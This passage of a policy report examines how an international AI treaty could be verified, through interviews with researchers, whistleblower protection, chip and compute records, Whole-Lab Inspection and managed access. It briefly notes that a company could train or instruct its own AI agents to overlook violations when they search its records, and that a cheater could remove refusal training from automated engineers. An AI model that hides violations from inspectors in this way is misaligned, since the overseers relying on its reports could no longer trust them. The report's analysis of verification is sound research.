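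In paragraph 10, the Security Council asked other governments to recommend people to interview. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of its part in the war, the British government gave the inspectors a database of about 6,000 names, though Britain had little information on who had worked on weapons after 1991. John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, thought that interviews could "uncover gaps in Iraq's cover story". But the British worried that the inspectors lacked the expertise to conduct them well.

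### Fourteen private interviews in Iraq

The first interviews were not fully private. In December 2002, an IAEA team questioned a scientist at Baghdad Technical University in an office chosen at random, without cameras or recorders. He asked for an Iraqi witness, according to UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* (2002). A joint press statement published by the IAEA (2003) reported that by 28 January 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and had held none. One of the 16 arrived at the hotel with an Iraqi official and would not speak without a witness.

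The IAEA was sometimes willing to compromise. In late January one of its teams flew by helicopter to a facility in northern Iraq to interview someone in private. The person declined a private interview, and the team conducted it with an official from Iraq's monitoring directorate present, according to another IAEA statement. UNMOVIC insisted on its own terms and obtained its first interview without a government monitor on 6 February, when a biological weapons scientist spoke to its inspectors in Baghdad. The interview lasted three and a half hours, according to VOA's *UN Inspectors Conduct Private Interviews with Iraqi Scientists* (2003).

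Recordings then became a second point of dispute. Reuters reported that the inspectors found taped meetings unacceptable because they believed recorders, as well as minders, inhibited the scientists. By 18 February, UNMOVIC had interviewed only three scientists privately without a tape. UN News (2003) reported that another biologist came alone but turned down the form of interview UNMOVIC proposed, so the interview did not go ahead.

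On 7 March, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that 10 of the 38 people asked so far had accepted his terms, seven of them in the previous week. He said Iraq seemed to have encouraged people not to ask for an official to be present or for the interview to be taped, but it was hard to ensure that interviews inside the country were free of undue influence. The Iraq Inquiry records that he intended to request interviews abroad shortly, but the war began less than two weeks later. In the end, UNMOVIC held 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

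The same inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and Iraq nearly always admitted them promptly. Iraqi officials could grant access to a site on demand, but scientists needed some reason to believe that talking was safe, and inspectors based in Baghdad could not give them one. Some American officials wanted the inspectors to remove weapons experts from Iraq, by force if necessary. Blix refused, and Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists* quotes him as saying, "We are not going to abduct anybody."

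After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the silence of 40 of the 54 people was poor evidence that Iraq had any. They may have feared their government, or that it would misread an innocent answer. An AI inspection body would have the same difficulty interpreting a refusal.

### MIRI's two versions of Article IX

Article IX would enforce MIRI's research ban by requiring each party to create or empower a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the banned topics and penalises those who violate the ban. The agency would also run a secure channel for researchers to report restricted results they come across by accident.

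International checks come on top of this. Under Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, the September 2025 text, the central agency would interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. It could also monitor their employment status and whereabouts, and place its own auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. In the November version, by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would conduct the interviews and supply the auditors. The researcher's home state could oversee an interview "to ensure no misconduct", and monitoring would cover only employment status.

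| | CWC | Resolution 1441 | MIRI, September 2025 | MIRI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be questioned | Staff of the inspected facility | Any official or other person | Past researchers on restricted topics and present ones in adjacent areas | Same as September |
| Who asks | The treaty organisation's inspectors | UNMOVIC and the IAEA | The central agency | The United States and China |
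| Government observer | Present | Only if the inspectors agree | Not addressed | The home state may oversee |
| Place | The inspected site | Anywhere, including abroad | Not specified | Not specified |

Home-state oversight of interviews has a legitimate purpose. A French researcher questioned by American and Chinese officials might well want a French official there to stop them from making threats or trying to obtain trade secrets. But the same rule would put a Chinese official beside a Chinese researcher who wanted to report a secret state project. An independent lawyer, chosen by the researcher from a list kept by the inspection body, could guard against misconduct without reporting to the government.

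In both versions, verification "could include" these measures, so neither gives inspectors a right to an interview. The parties promise to assist with whatever methods the agreement's research-controls staff develop. A government could accept Article IX and still argue later that it had never agreed to make a particular person available.

### How many people Article IX could cover

Scher and colleagues think that frontier AI development depends on a few hundred people. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, partly by adding up the contributors named in papers and announcements for six models, which came to 2,708. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main chip and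 hardware companies, and perhaps tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

Private interviews in Iraq often lasted between two and a half and four hours. If each team held two interviews a day, 200 days a year, 13 teams could question 5,000 people annually. The conference attendees would require 175 teams, and a million hardware workers would require 2,500. In late January 2003, the UN had 111 inspectors in Iraq for all tasks. Annual interviews are therefore realistic for the leading companies' staff, but inspectors would have to sample any larger group.

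Scher and colleagues propose monitoring semiconductor companies rather than their individual workers, because a few rogue employees would struggle to build a chip factory. The approach is weaker for research on unfamiliar kinds of AI, which might involve only a few people and common hardware. Those people might never have worked for a top company, so a list based on past employment would not include them.

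### Whether interviews would work

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and likely to be effective. They estimate that both would take less than a year to prepare, while most of the technical methods they examine would need years of development. They want interviews to take place in neutral settings with guarantees of safety. The November agreement, whose lead author co-wrote the study, contains neither condition.

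Baker and colleagues are less confident about interviews, which they treat as one of six largely independent "layers" of verification. They call this layer simple and well precedented, but consider its effectiveness unclear, since it depends on whether accomplices can lie without being detected. Better lie-detection technology would help, but they decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

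Baker and colleagues see more value in combining interviews with technical checks. To defeat a monitoring device, a state might need specialists to find its weaknesses and technicians to tamper with it, any of whom might talk. Such testimony may become less useful as AI systems take over engineering work, because a violation would then need fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. But a cheater could remove that training, leaving inspectors dependent on human witnesses again.

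### Protection for whistleblowers

A whistleblower can come forward even if inspectors would not have thought to interview them. Article X.2, which is almost identical in the two MIRI versions, protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and others who, in good faith, give credible information about a violation or another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. It also protects their relatives and close associates who help or are at risk.

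The November text by Scher and colleagues requires parties to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, threats, prosecution, visa cancellation and imprisonment. It voids non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms where they would limit a protected disclosure. Parties offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and coordinate a safe route out. The inspection body must maintain a confidential reporting channel that allows anonymous use.

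Mistreating a whistleblower or exposing a protected identity without authority is itself a violation of the agreement. The executive council can respond to both with the measures it has for other violations, such as extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware or a call for sanctions. If a government jailed an engineer for reporting a hidden cluster, the council might be able to prove the retaliation before it could prove that the cluster existed.

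Scher and colleagues point out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards protect informants from their own governments. The precedents they cite for asylum come from American law. A 1949 act allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to weapons and high-technology scientists from former Soviet and Baltic states. Both acts admitted people whose knowledge the United States wanted. Article X.2 would require much more of a government, which would have to agree in advance to let its own citizens reveal its secrets and leave.

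The protection also has gaps. The article expressly voids contract terms but does not mention official-secrets laws. Its ban on criminal retaliation would have to override them, which would require new legislation in many countries. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and colleagues think it may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover AI whistleblowers. An interviewee who describes only lawful work is probably not a whistleblower, since the definition requires information about a violation or a grave danger. His employer could then sue him for revealing a trade secret, and Article IX would not protect him.

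Communicating safely is also hard in a country that watches its researchers closely. An encrypted message offers little protection if the sender's computer is compromised or a camera can see the screen. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected party regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could check the employer's declarations on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives.

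The visits would also give the employer some protection. Both sides would agree on the permitted questions beforehand, and employees could tell their company if inspectors pressed them for anything else. An employer might send impostors or leave out the people who knew most, but inspectors could check the group against publications and social media, and an impostor could decide to talk. Sending every employee would be impractical at companies such as TSMC and Amazon Web Services, which each have around 100,000.

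Money could persuade some people to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, giving them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips contributed to. Baker and colleagues would reward only allegations that someone else had confirmed, to discourage false ones. Article X.2 sets no reward. Scher and colleagues note that governments could add one, but that it might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

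### When a scientist declines to speak

Resolution 1441 obliged Iraq to provide access to people but did not oblige those people to talk. Under an AI agreement, a government could tell a researcher to attend an interview, keep its officials out of the room and promise not to punish honest answers. But it could not always lawfully force the researcher to answer, because some answers would amount to a confession.

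Article IX requires parties to penalise people who conduct restricted research, so researchers who describe such work in interviews are likely to incriminate themselves. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment allows people to refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. Congress could require researchers to attend interviews, but a researcher who had worked on a banned training method could still decline to discuss it. The protection generally does not cover messages that people have already written.

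The government can overcome such a refusal by granting immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may compel testimony if it cannot use that testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against the witness. Prosecutors can still bring a case based on independent evidence. Immunity would often be a good exchange for an inspection body, which needs to know whether the state broke the agreement more than it needs to see one researcher convicted.

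Domestic immunity is a less complete solution when foreign officials conduct the interviews. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not excuse a witness from testifying if he fears prosecution only in another country. Congress could thus compel an American researcher with domestic immunity to answer Chinese interviewers, even if China might use the answers against him. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that parties might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If they did, a promise of immunity from one government would do little to reassure a witness. The agreement would need to bar all parties from using interview answers to prosecute the person who gave them.

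Protection against self-incrimination varies by country. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars compelling people who face a criminal charge to testify against themselves. The United States is a party to the covenant, but China signed it in 1998 and has not ratified it. China's Criminal Procedure Law forbids forcing anyone to prove their own guilt, but it also requires suspects to answer investigators' questions truthfully. An AI treaty that relied on each party's existing law would give researchers in the two leading AI powers unequal rights.

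A researcher's refusal to be interviewed should not automatically put the state in breach. The state should be in breach if it fails to bring the researcher to the interview, insists on sending an observer, makes threats or withholds the agreed immunity. To check whether the refusal is the researcher's own choice, inspectors could require the researcher to decline in person and in private, then ask whether anyone had given instructions about what to say. A frightened researcher might still deny it, so the option of leaving the country with family matters.

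Baker and colleagues note that an inspection body can presume a violation when a party does not cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the lack of cooperation as itself a violation. A single scientist's silence is too weak a basis for that presumption, but a pattern across many people is stronger evidence. When all 16 people whom UNMOVIC approached insisted on terms that were not private, government pressure was a more plausible explanation than 16 separate decisions. The pattern still did not show what the government was hiding, if anything. Recording each refusal and the reason for it, as is done under the chemical convention, would at least let the council see such a pattern develop.

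### Could governments misuse the tracking?

A government that wanted to control its scientists could use Article IX as an internationally approved reason to keep a list of AI researchers, question them and follow their careers. Under the September text, it would also have a reason to know where they were. The list would include people in "adjacent areas" who had broken no rule. The treaty's officials could also widen the definition of restricted research, which would increase the number of people under observation.

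Scher and colleagues accept that states could misuse the tracking of researchers, the centralisation of chips and the monitoring of training runs for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology, with little public oversight and few means of removing them. An agreement that prevented this would give governments time to create institutions that could govern such a system.

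They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To prevent abuse of any new powers, they suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and transparency.

The comparison with a privately owned superintelligence persuades only those who think one is likely to be built and to obey its owners. It also weighs a danger to everybody against a danger to particular people, and a lower overall risk would be little help to a researcher in prison. Existing American surveillance shows that such powers are possible, but not that governments use them with restraint. Scher and colleagues' safeguards would answer more of the objection if the agreement set them out in detail.

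The November text drops the monitoring of researchers' whereabouts, one of the worst features, although its list of methods is open-ended and officials could restore the monitoring. The text is more intrusive in another respect, because the United States and China receive all the technical body's information. The employment records of researchers in Taiwan or France would therefore go to both powers' verification efforts, which build on their intelligence services. Multilateral control would do little to protect those researchers.

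Scher and colleagues cite a less coercive precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which was established in 1994 and kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in contact with foreign colleagues. A similar centre for AI researchers who lost their work under the agreement would know where they were employed because it would be paying them. Paying the few thousand people at the leading companies would be affordable, but the centre could not track anyone who refused the money.

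## Access to data: chip records, computing logs, code and company communications

AI companies keep records of the chips they buy, the electricity they use and the jobs their computers run, and they store their staff's code and messages. Inspectors who could demand these records would depend less on staff being willing to talk. But they would have to determine whether the records were accurate and whether the company had handed over all of them.

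Under Article VII of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, operators of declared data centres could be required to declare their chips' workloads, meaning jobs such as training a model or answering users' questions. The agreement's technical body could then have declared workloads rerun to check the declarations. Other proposals would also give inspectors access to source code and staff messages.

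### What each record can show

| Record | Question it answers | How it could be false or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many AI chips exist, and who bought them? | Smugglers and shell companies hide the real owner; older sales may be hard to trace |
| Chip location | Are the chips where the register puts them? | Someone moves chips between visits or fakes a chip's location signal |
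| Power use | How hard did the chips work? | A site generates its own electricity; different jobs draw similar power |
| Workload and billing logs | Which jobs ran, when, for whom and on how many chips? | Operators delete or relabel jobs; customers split work between providers |
| Training records | How did the developer produce this model? | The developer invents a plausible history |
| Source code | Which methods and experiments are staff working on? | Staff keep prohibited code somewhere else |
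| Model weights | What can the model do, and is it the declared one? | The developer hands over a different or weaker model |
| Staff messages and worklogs | Who ordered the work, and why? | People speak in person or use private accounts |
| Financial records | Has the organisation paid for something it did not declare? | Someone forges invoices or pays through another body |

Chips are the easiest of these to count. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will let many sites train a model together. Inspectors could start at once by counting the chips at each declared site and installing cameras to show whether any are removed.

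Chips might also report their own locations. A chip would use a secret key to sign its replies to servers around the world, and the servers would time the replies. A very fast reply must have come from nearby. But anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to need either new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one, as well as better protection against tampering.

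For workload logs, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit meant for American export controls that an AI treaty could copy. Cloud providers, which rent out computers, would calculate how much computing each customer had used:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Twice a year, providers would send the totals to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. Providers would also send supporting billing records and records of utilisation, which is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves.

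A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation uses about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the MIRI ceiling. If the provider reported 20 per cent instead, the reported total would be about half the ceiling, even with the correct number of chips and rental period. The customer could also rent 250 chips from each of four providers, so that none would see more than a quarter of the run. To counter such splitting, the paper suggests a platform on which providers share information. Reports twice a year would also be too slow for a treaty that aims to stop a run like this one, which would take a month.

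Training records let inspectors test a developer's account of how it made a model. Baker and colleagues propose that developers declare the training code, the data, the finished weights and intermediate results saved during training. Inspectors would pick random segments of the run, repeat them on computers they trusted and check whether the results roughly matched. Repeating a few segments takes much less computing than repeating the whole run. But a developer might be able to construct intermediate results that pass the test without having done the declared training, and researchers do not yet have a complete set of tests for such fakes.

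With weights, the main risk is that inspectors test the wrong model, which cryptographic commitments can reduce. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a commitment in *Verification for International AI Governance* as a short string, computed from a file, that fixes the file's contents without revealing them. If the developer supplies a commitment when training ends and another when the model goes into use, inspectors can confirm that the two files are identical. They would still need good tests of what the model can do, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is at an early stage.

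Financial records are weaker evidence, but they can show inspectors where to look. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. Even if the invoices added up, an inspector would want to know why an AI company had run so many weather simulations.

### Comparing the records

An operator can falsify one record fairly easily, but to avoid detection it would also have to falsify every other record of the same chips or job, including some that other organisations hold.

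The most useful comparison is between chips sold and chips declared. Manufacturers would hand over production and sales records, and inspectors would subtract the chips listed on parties' registers and those that owners could prove they had destroyed. The remainder would be equivalent to "material unaccounted for" in a nuclear inspection. Even a small remainder could matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. One per cent of those would be about 40,000, roughly four times as many as in the hypothetical warehouse described earlier.

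Checking every chip would be a huge task, so Baker and colleagues propose tracking a random sample of chips from the factory to destruction, using inspections, cameras and identification marks that are hard to copy. They expect chips already in use to be a problem, although inspectors could perhaps trace many of them.

At a declared data centre, inspectors would compare the chips' capacity with the declared work, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If inspectors can confirm the use of 97 per cent of them, 7,200 remain unexplained, equivalent to 300 chips running all day. At 40 per cent utilisation, 300 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three months.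 An unexplained 3 per cent of chip-hours at one large site could therefore hide a run that the MIRI agreement prohibits.

Baker and colleagues set themselves the easier task of detecting the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so even the low end of their range is above MIRI's ceiling. They acknowledge that small violations could go undetected within the margin of error. A treaty with a low ceiling would need more exact records than their methods are designed to provide.

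Power measurements can expose a false entry in the workload log. According to Baker and colleagues, an operator hiding work may leave any of three signs: its declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, its chips draw more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use does not fit them. For example, a provider that reported 20 per cent utilisation when the true figure was 40 might show the extra power draw. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about recognising the type of job from power data alone when a government is trying to disguise it. They think it might be feasible if inspectors could see the code briefly and learn the power pattern of each kind of job.

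Researchers have begun to test on real hardware whether a processor's supply current can be used to check what its operator declares it is running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from an Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre processor, during training, the running of finished models and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, training is hidden inside what the operator would have declared as serving users, which is the deception a treaty would most need to catch. A method that worked on one type of processor would still have to work across a data centre with thousands of processors.

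Inspectors could also check an operator's declarations against its network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspecting side capture all data entering or leaving a data centre and store a time-stamped fingerprint, or hash, of it. This is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator must later show that its declared workloads match the stored fingerprints, so it could not rewrite its records after learning what inspectors suspected. Inspectors would need a separate check to determine whether a declared workload was allowed.

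These comparisons are stronger when different people keep the records. A government planning to cheat might control the AI company, the electricity supplier and a domestic chipmaker, and could make all three falsify their records to match. Records from foreign suppliers and readings from the inspectors' own instruments would be harder to falsify.

### An illustration: sampling a workload log

A large data centre may log far more jobs than inspectors could read, so they would have to sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the logged jobs is prohibited and that inspectors examine *n* entries chosen at random. The chance that one entry is innocent is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* are innocent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of meeting at least one prohibited job is:

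1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the jobs in a computing log are prohibited and inspectors check 300 at random, there is about a 95 per cent chance that they will check at least one prohibited job. The chance is nearly the same for any log much larger than the sample. These figures are hypothetical.

The chance of detection falls quickly as violations become rarer. If 0.1 per cent of jobs are prohibited, 300 checks have only about a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and inspectors would need roughly 3,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. Detection also depends on inspectors recognising the prohibited jobs they check. If they recognised only half of them, the chance in the original example would be 78 per cent.

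A single training run might occupy thousands of chips for weeks and still be only one of a million entries in a computing log. Checking 300 random entries would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors could avoid this problem by sampling chip-hours instead of entries. If the run took up 1 per cent of all chip-hours, checking 300 random chip-hours would give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors could also examine the largest jobs first.

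Sampling the log does not work if the log is forged. If an operator deletes the prohibited jobs, or gives them all convincing false descriptions, inspectors cannot recognise any of them, and the formula gives a zero probability of detection however many entries are checked. Inspectors would have to check the entries against other evidence, by re-running a sampled job or comparing it with power and traffic data. The calculation also does not cover undeclared sites, because their jobs were never in the log.

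### Whole-Lab Inspection

Much of the difficulty of verification so far comes from inferring what a company is doing from limited records. Under Whole-Lab Inspection, governments would let inspectors see nearly everything. The proposal appeared in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026. A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the request. The commentary argues that human inspectors could already verify an agreement with China, although some supporters of a slowdown thought an agreement would have to wait years for better verification technology.

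The United States and China would each admit the other's inspectors to its frontier AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and read-only access to corporate communications, worklogs, code repositories and computing telemetry (automatic measurements of what the chips are doing). They could see about as much as a company's chief information security officer but could not operate its systems. They would also work beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand.

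AI Frontiers expects data access to be simple to arrange because companies already monitor themselves. According to the commentary, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation, and they constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors would get permission to read these records. They could direct AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, to search the records and pass possible violations to a person.

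The commentary argues that, with this access, inspectors could verify limits that can't be checked by counting chips or operations. Its main concern is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design more capable successors faster than people can supervise them. To prevent one, inspectors would find the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were research into making AI more capable. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, monitor how much computing the company spends running models internally, and stop AI systems from starting training runs or authorising new releases.

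Limits would also apply to post-training, the further training a model receives after its main run. Inspectors would measure how much it improved a model's abilities and efficiency. If the model improved too much, the rules could bar the company from releasing it or from using the kind of training exercises that produced the gain. Inspectors could see from the datasets whether a company was training for coding, computer use or medical diagnosis, and governments could permit some subjects and forbid others. Safety training that did not greatly increase a model's capabilities could continue, as could narrow scientific work in fields such as medicine.

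Inspectors could also check that a company had refitted a data centre so that it could run finished models but not carry out a model's main training run, and that its emergency switches would shut AI systems down quickly. To find projects outside the inspected companies, the two governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing that the visible projects declared, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution. According to the paper, these measures might support a slowdown for many years, while the two countries could develop more sophisticated ones. The paper accepts that inspectors would see trade secrets, but argues that rivals can already steal most of them.

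The proposal works best against a company that tries to break the rules in the course of its ordinary work. A large training run needs code, data, chips and a team that communicates every day. Faking all of that while inspectors watched would be much harder than editing a log before an annual visit. Messages also help inspectors learn the purpose of a job that a log may only show ran on 5,000 chips, such as whether staff were fixing a safety problem or trying to build a more capable model.

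Access to a company's records is less effective against a government that moves the prohibited work elsewhere. A separate team with its own chat system and code repository would not appear in those records, even if inspectors had full access to them. Inspectors might notice that senior researchers had stopped writing code or that chips had left the building, but they would depend on chip records and intelligence to find the second project.

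Read-only access stops inspectors from changing records, but the company could still change them later. Inspectors would need to keep copies or store a digital fingerprint of each day's files to detect such changes, and the commentary does not specify which. Using the company's own AI agents to search for violations would also be risky, because the company could train or instruct them to overlook some.

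The commentary compares these inspections to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads. Warhead inspections are a good precedent for letting a rival's officials into secret places, but a weaker one for what the officials would do there. Inspectors can usually agree on how many warheads are in front of them, but they may disagree about whether an experiment that makes a model more reliable is safety work or capabilities research, and it can be both.

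A less intrusive version already has support in the industry. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao says Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving independent evaluators employee-level access while a model is in development. Zhao adds that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public, though Chinese rules do not give outside evaluators a continuing place in a laboratory. Both arrangements put domestic regulators or independent experts inside a company, whereas Whole-Lab Inspection would admit a rival government.

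### The layered alternative

Baker and colleagues want to confirm compliance while revealing as little as possible, and they divide the work into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres are doing no large undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden cluster. A government that wants to cheat will do so wherever inspection is weakest. Whole-Lab Inspection would probably do well on the first three tasks at the companies it covered, so its overall strength would depend on how well inspectors could use chip records to rule out hidden clusters.

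Each of Baker and colleagues' six layers is meant to cover all four tasks, so that one can fail without ruining the system. Three rely on people: interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence. The other three rely on equipment:

- Security features inside AI chips would produce signed certificates of what each chip had run.
- Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
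- Sensors would measure power use and other physical signals, and separate trusted computers would re-run parts of the declared work.

A fixed test might give inspectors only a pass or a fail, whereas under Whole-Lab Inspection they would read the code themselves. The test is less flexible, because it has to anticipate every trick and can't follow up something odd as a person can. Baker and colleagues are unsure when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough, but suggest that AI auditors might eventually combine flexibility with confidentiality, because they could design new tests as they went along and then have their memories wiped.

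Baker and colleagues consider only the three human layers close to ready, and expect that governments could get around the technical ones until substantial research is done. Some chips already have the relevant security features, but Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chips avoid that expense, but the most effective network taps would require redesigned equipment, and precise power accounting might need a sensor on every chip.

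Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford reach a similar view of what is ready. Their report rates five families of agreement and finds that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common AI project. States could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

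To check data centres, Harack and colleagues propose that the inspected party's computers produce commitments to all the code and data they use. The parties would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where the inspected party would later load the true data without showing it to the other side's officials. Programs there would check that the data matched the commitments and complied with the rules. The commitments could come from security features already in some leading chips or from new networking hardware. That hardware might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, but it is unclear how much it would cost or how long it would take to deploy widely. Harack and colleagues also call for research on whether the chips' security features can survive extremely sophisticated attacks, and on how to secure a neutral data centre against everyone.

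Different assumptions explain much of the apparent conflict between these ratings and the claim in AI Frontiers that an agreement needs no new technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that treaties will cover secret military and intelligence work, that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, and that verification must protect every party's secrets. AI Frontiers assumes that the United States and China will be alarmed enough to expose their leading companies to each other. Scher and Thiergart connect the two positions by observing that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

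Even if governments accept the exposure, researchers disagree about how far an agreement can rely on verification centred on people. Harack and colleagues doubt that it is reliable enough to support an agreement by itself, though they think it could be set up quickly and used alongside other methods. Whole-Lab Inspection, by contrast, relies almost entirely on people and on records that the inspected company produces. That approach could probably support a temporary slowdown at a few known companies. Under a long-term ban with a low computing limit, however, governments would be relying on inspectors to notice a project that might need only a few hundred chips.

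Article VII of Scher and colleagues' agreement requires an operator to switch off its chips if the technical body decides that neither people nor equipment can give it sufficient assurance about how they are being used. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep checking that the chips stay off. Operators would have a strong reason to keep complete records, because they could lose the use of their data centre over a gap. But an honest operator with poor records would lose it too, and as long as the technical methods remain unfinished, the technical body could find the evidence insufficient at almost any site.

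## Protecting secrets while inspectors are on site

The records that would clear an honest AI company are often the ones it most wants to keep private. Inspectors can use training code and logs to check that a run stayed within the limit, but a competitor could use them to repeat the run. A data centre's job records may reveal what its customers are working on. If the building also serves an army or an intelligence agency, foreign inspectors may learn about military work unrelated to the agreement.

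Model weights are probably the worst secret to lose, because a thief can use a copy immediately. A stolen chemical process still needs a factory and raw materials. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive or transfers over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour. Compressed to one byte per weight, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. They put the combined memory of 16 H100s at 1,280 gigabytes, so a thief could run the model on a cluster of that size. The agreement's limits on training would not prevent this, since the model is already trained.

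### Managed access under the chemical convention

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, saw the same conflict between checking compliance and protecting trade secrets in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It called the tradeoff unavoidable but thought companies could reduce the danger by preparing for inspections. The convention's solution is managed access, which *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out in full.

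Before the inspectors enter, the inspected party briefs them and may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors draw up a plan, and the two sides negotiate how much of each place the inspectors will see. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable. They may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the accusation, or keep material that later proves irrelevant.

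The annex then lists measures that the inspected party may take to protect its secrets. Most of them would hide more at a data centre than at a chemical plant:

| Measure | At a chemical plant | At an AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Tanks, pipes and residues stay in view | Hides little, because most records are electronic |
| Shroud displays, stores and equipment, including computers | Inspectors can still take samples nearby | May hide the cabling that shows whether a hall could train a model |
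| Log off computers and turn off data displays | Hides production figures but not chemicals | Hides the logs, the main evidence of what the chips did |
| Limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals | Can expose a banned agent without revealing a product's recipe | Needs a substitute, such as a program that reports only whether a run exceeded the limit |
| Let inspectors choose a set share of buildings or rooms at random | Protects most rooms while leaving each at risk of a visit | Works best if the violation fills several halls |
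| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors | Fewer people see the secret | One person may lack the expertise to understand the whole system |

Random selection is the easiest of these to transfer. Suppose a data centre has 20 halls and inspectors may enter five of their choice. If a banned run occupies one hall, they have a 25 per cent chance of entering it. If it occupies four, the chance of entering at least one rises to about 72 per cent. But the inspectors still have to recognise the run once inside, which they could not do if the operator had logged off every screen.

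The convention also requires the inspected party to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and seizures. The party may protect its national security, but may not use that right to hide a violation. If it withholds full access to a place, an activity or information, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. For example, it could lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway.

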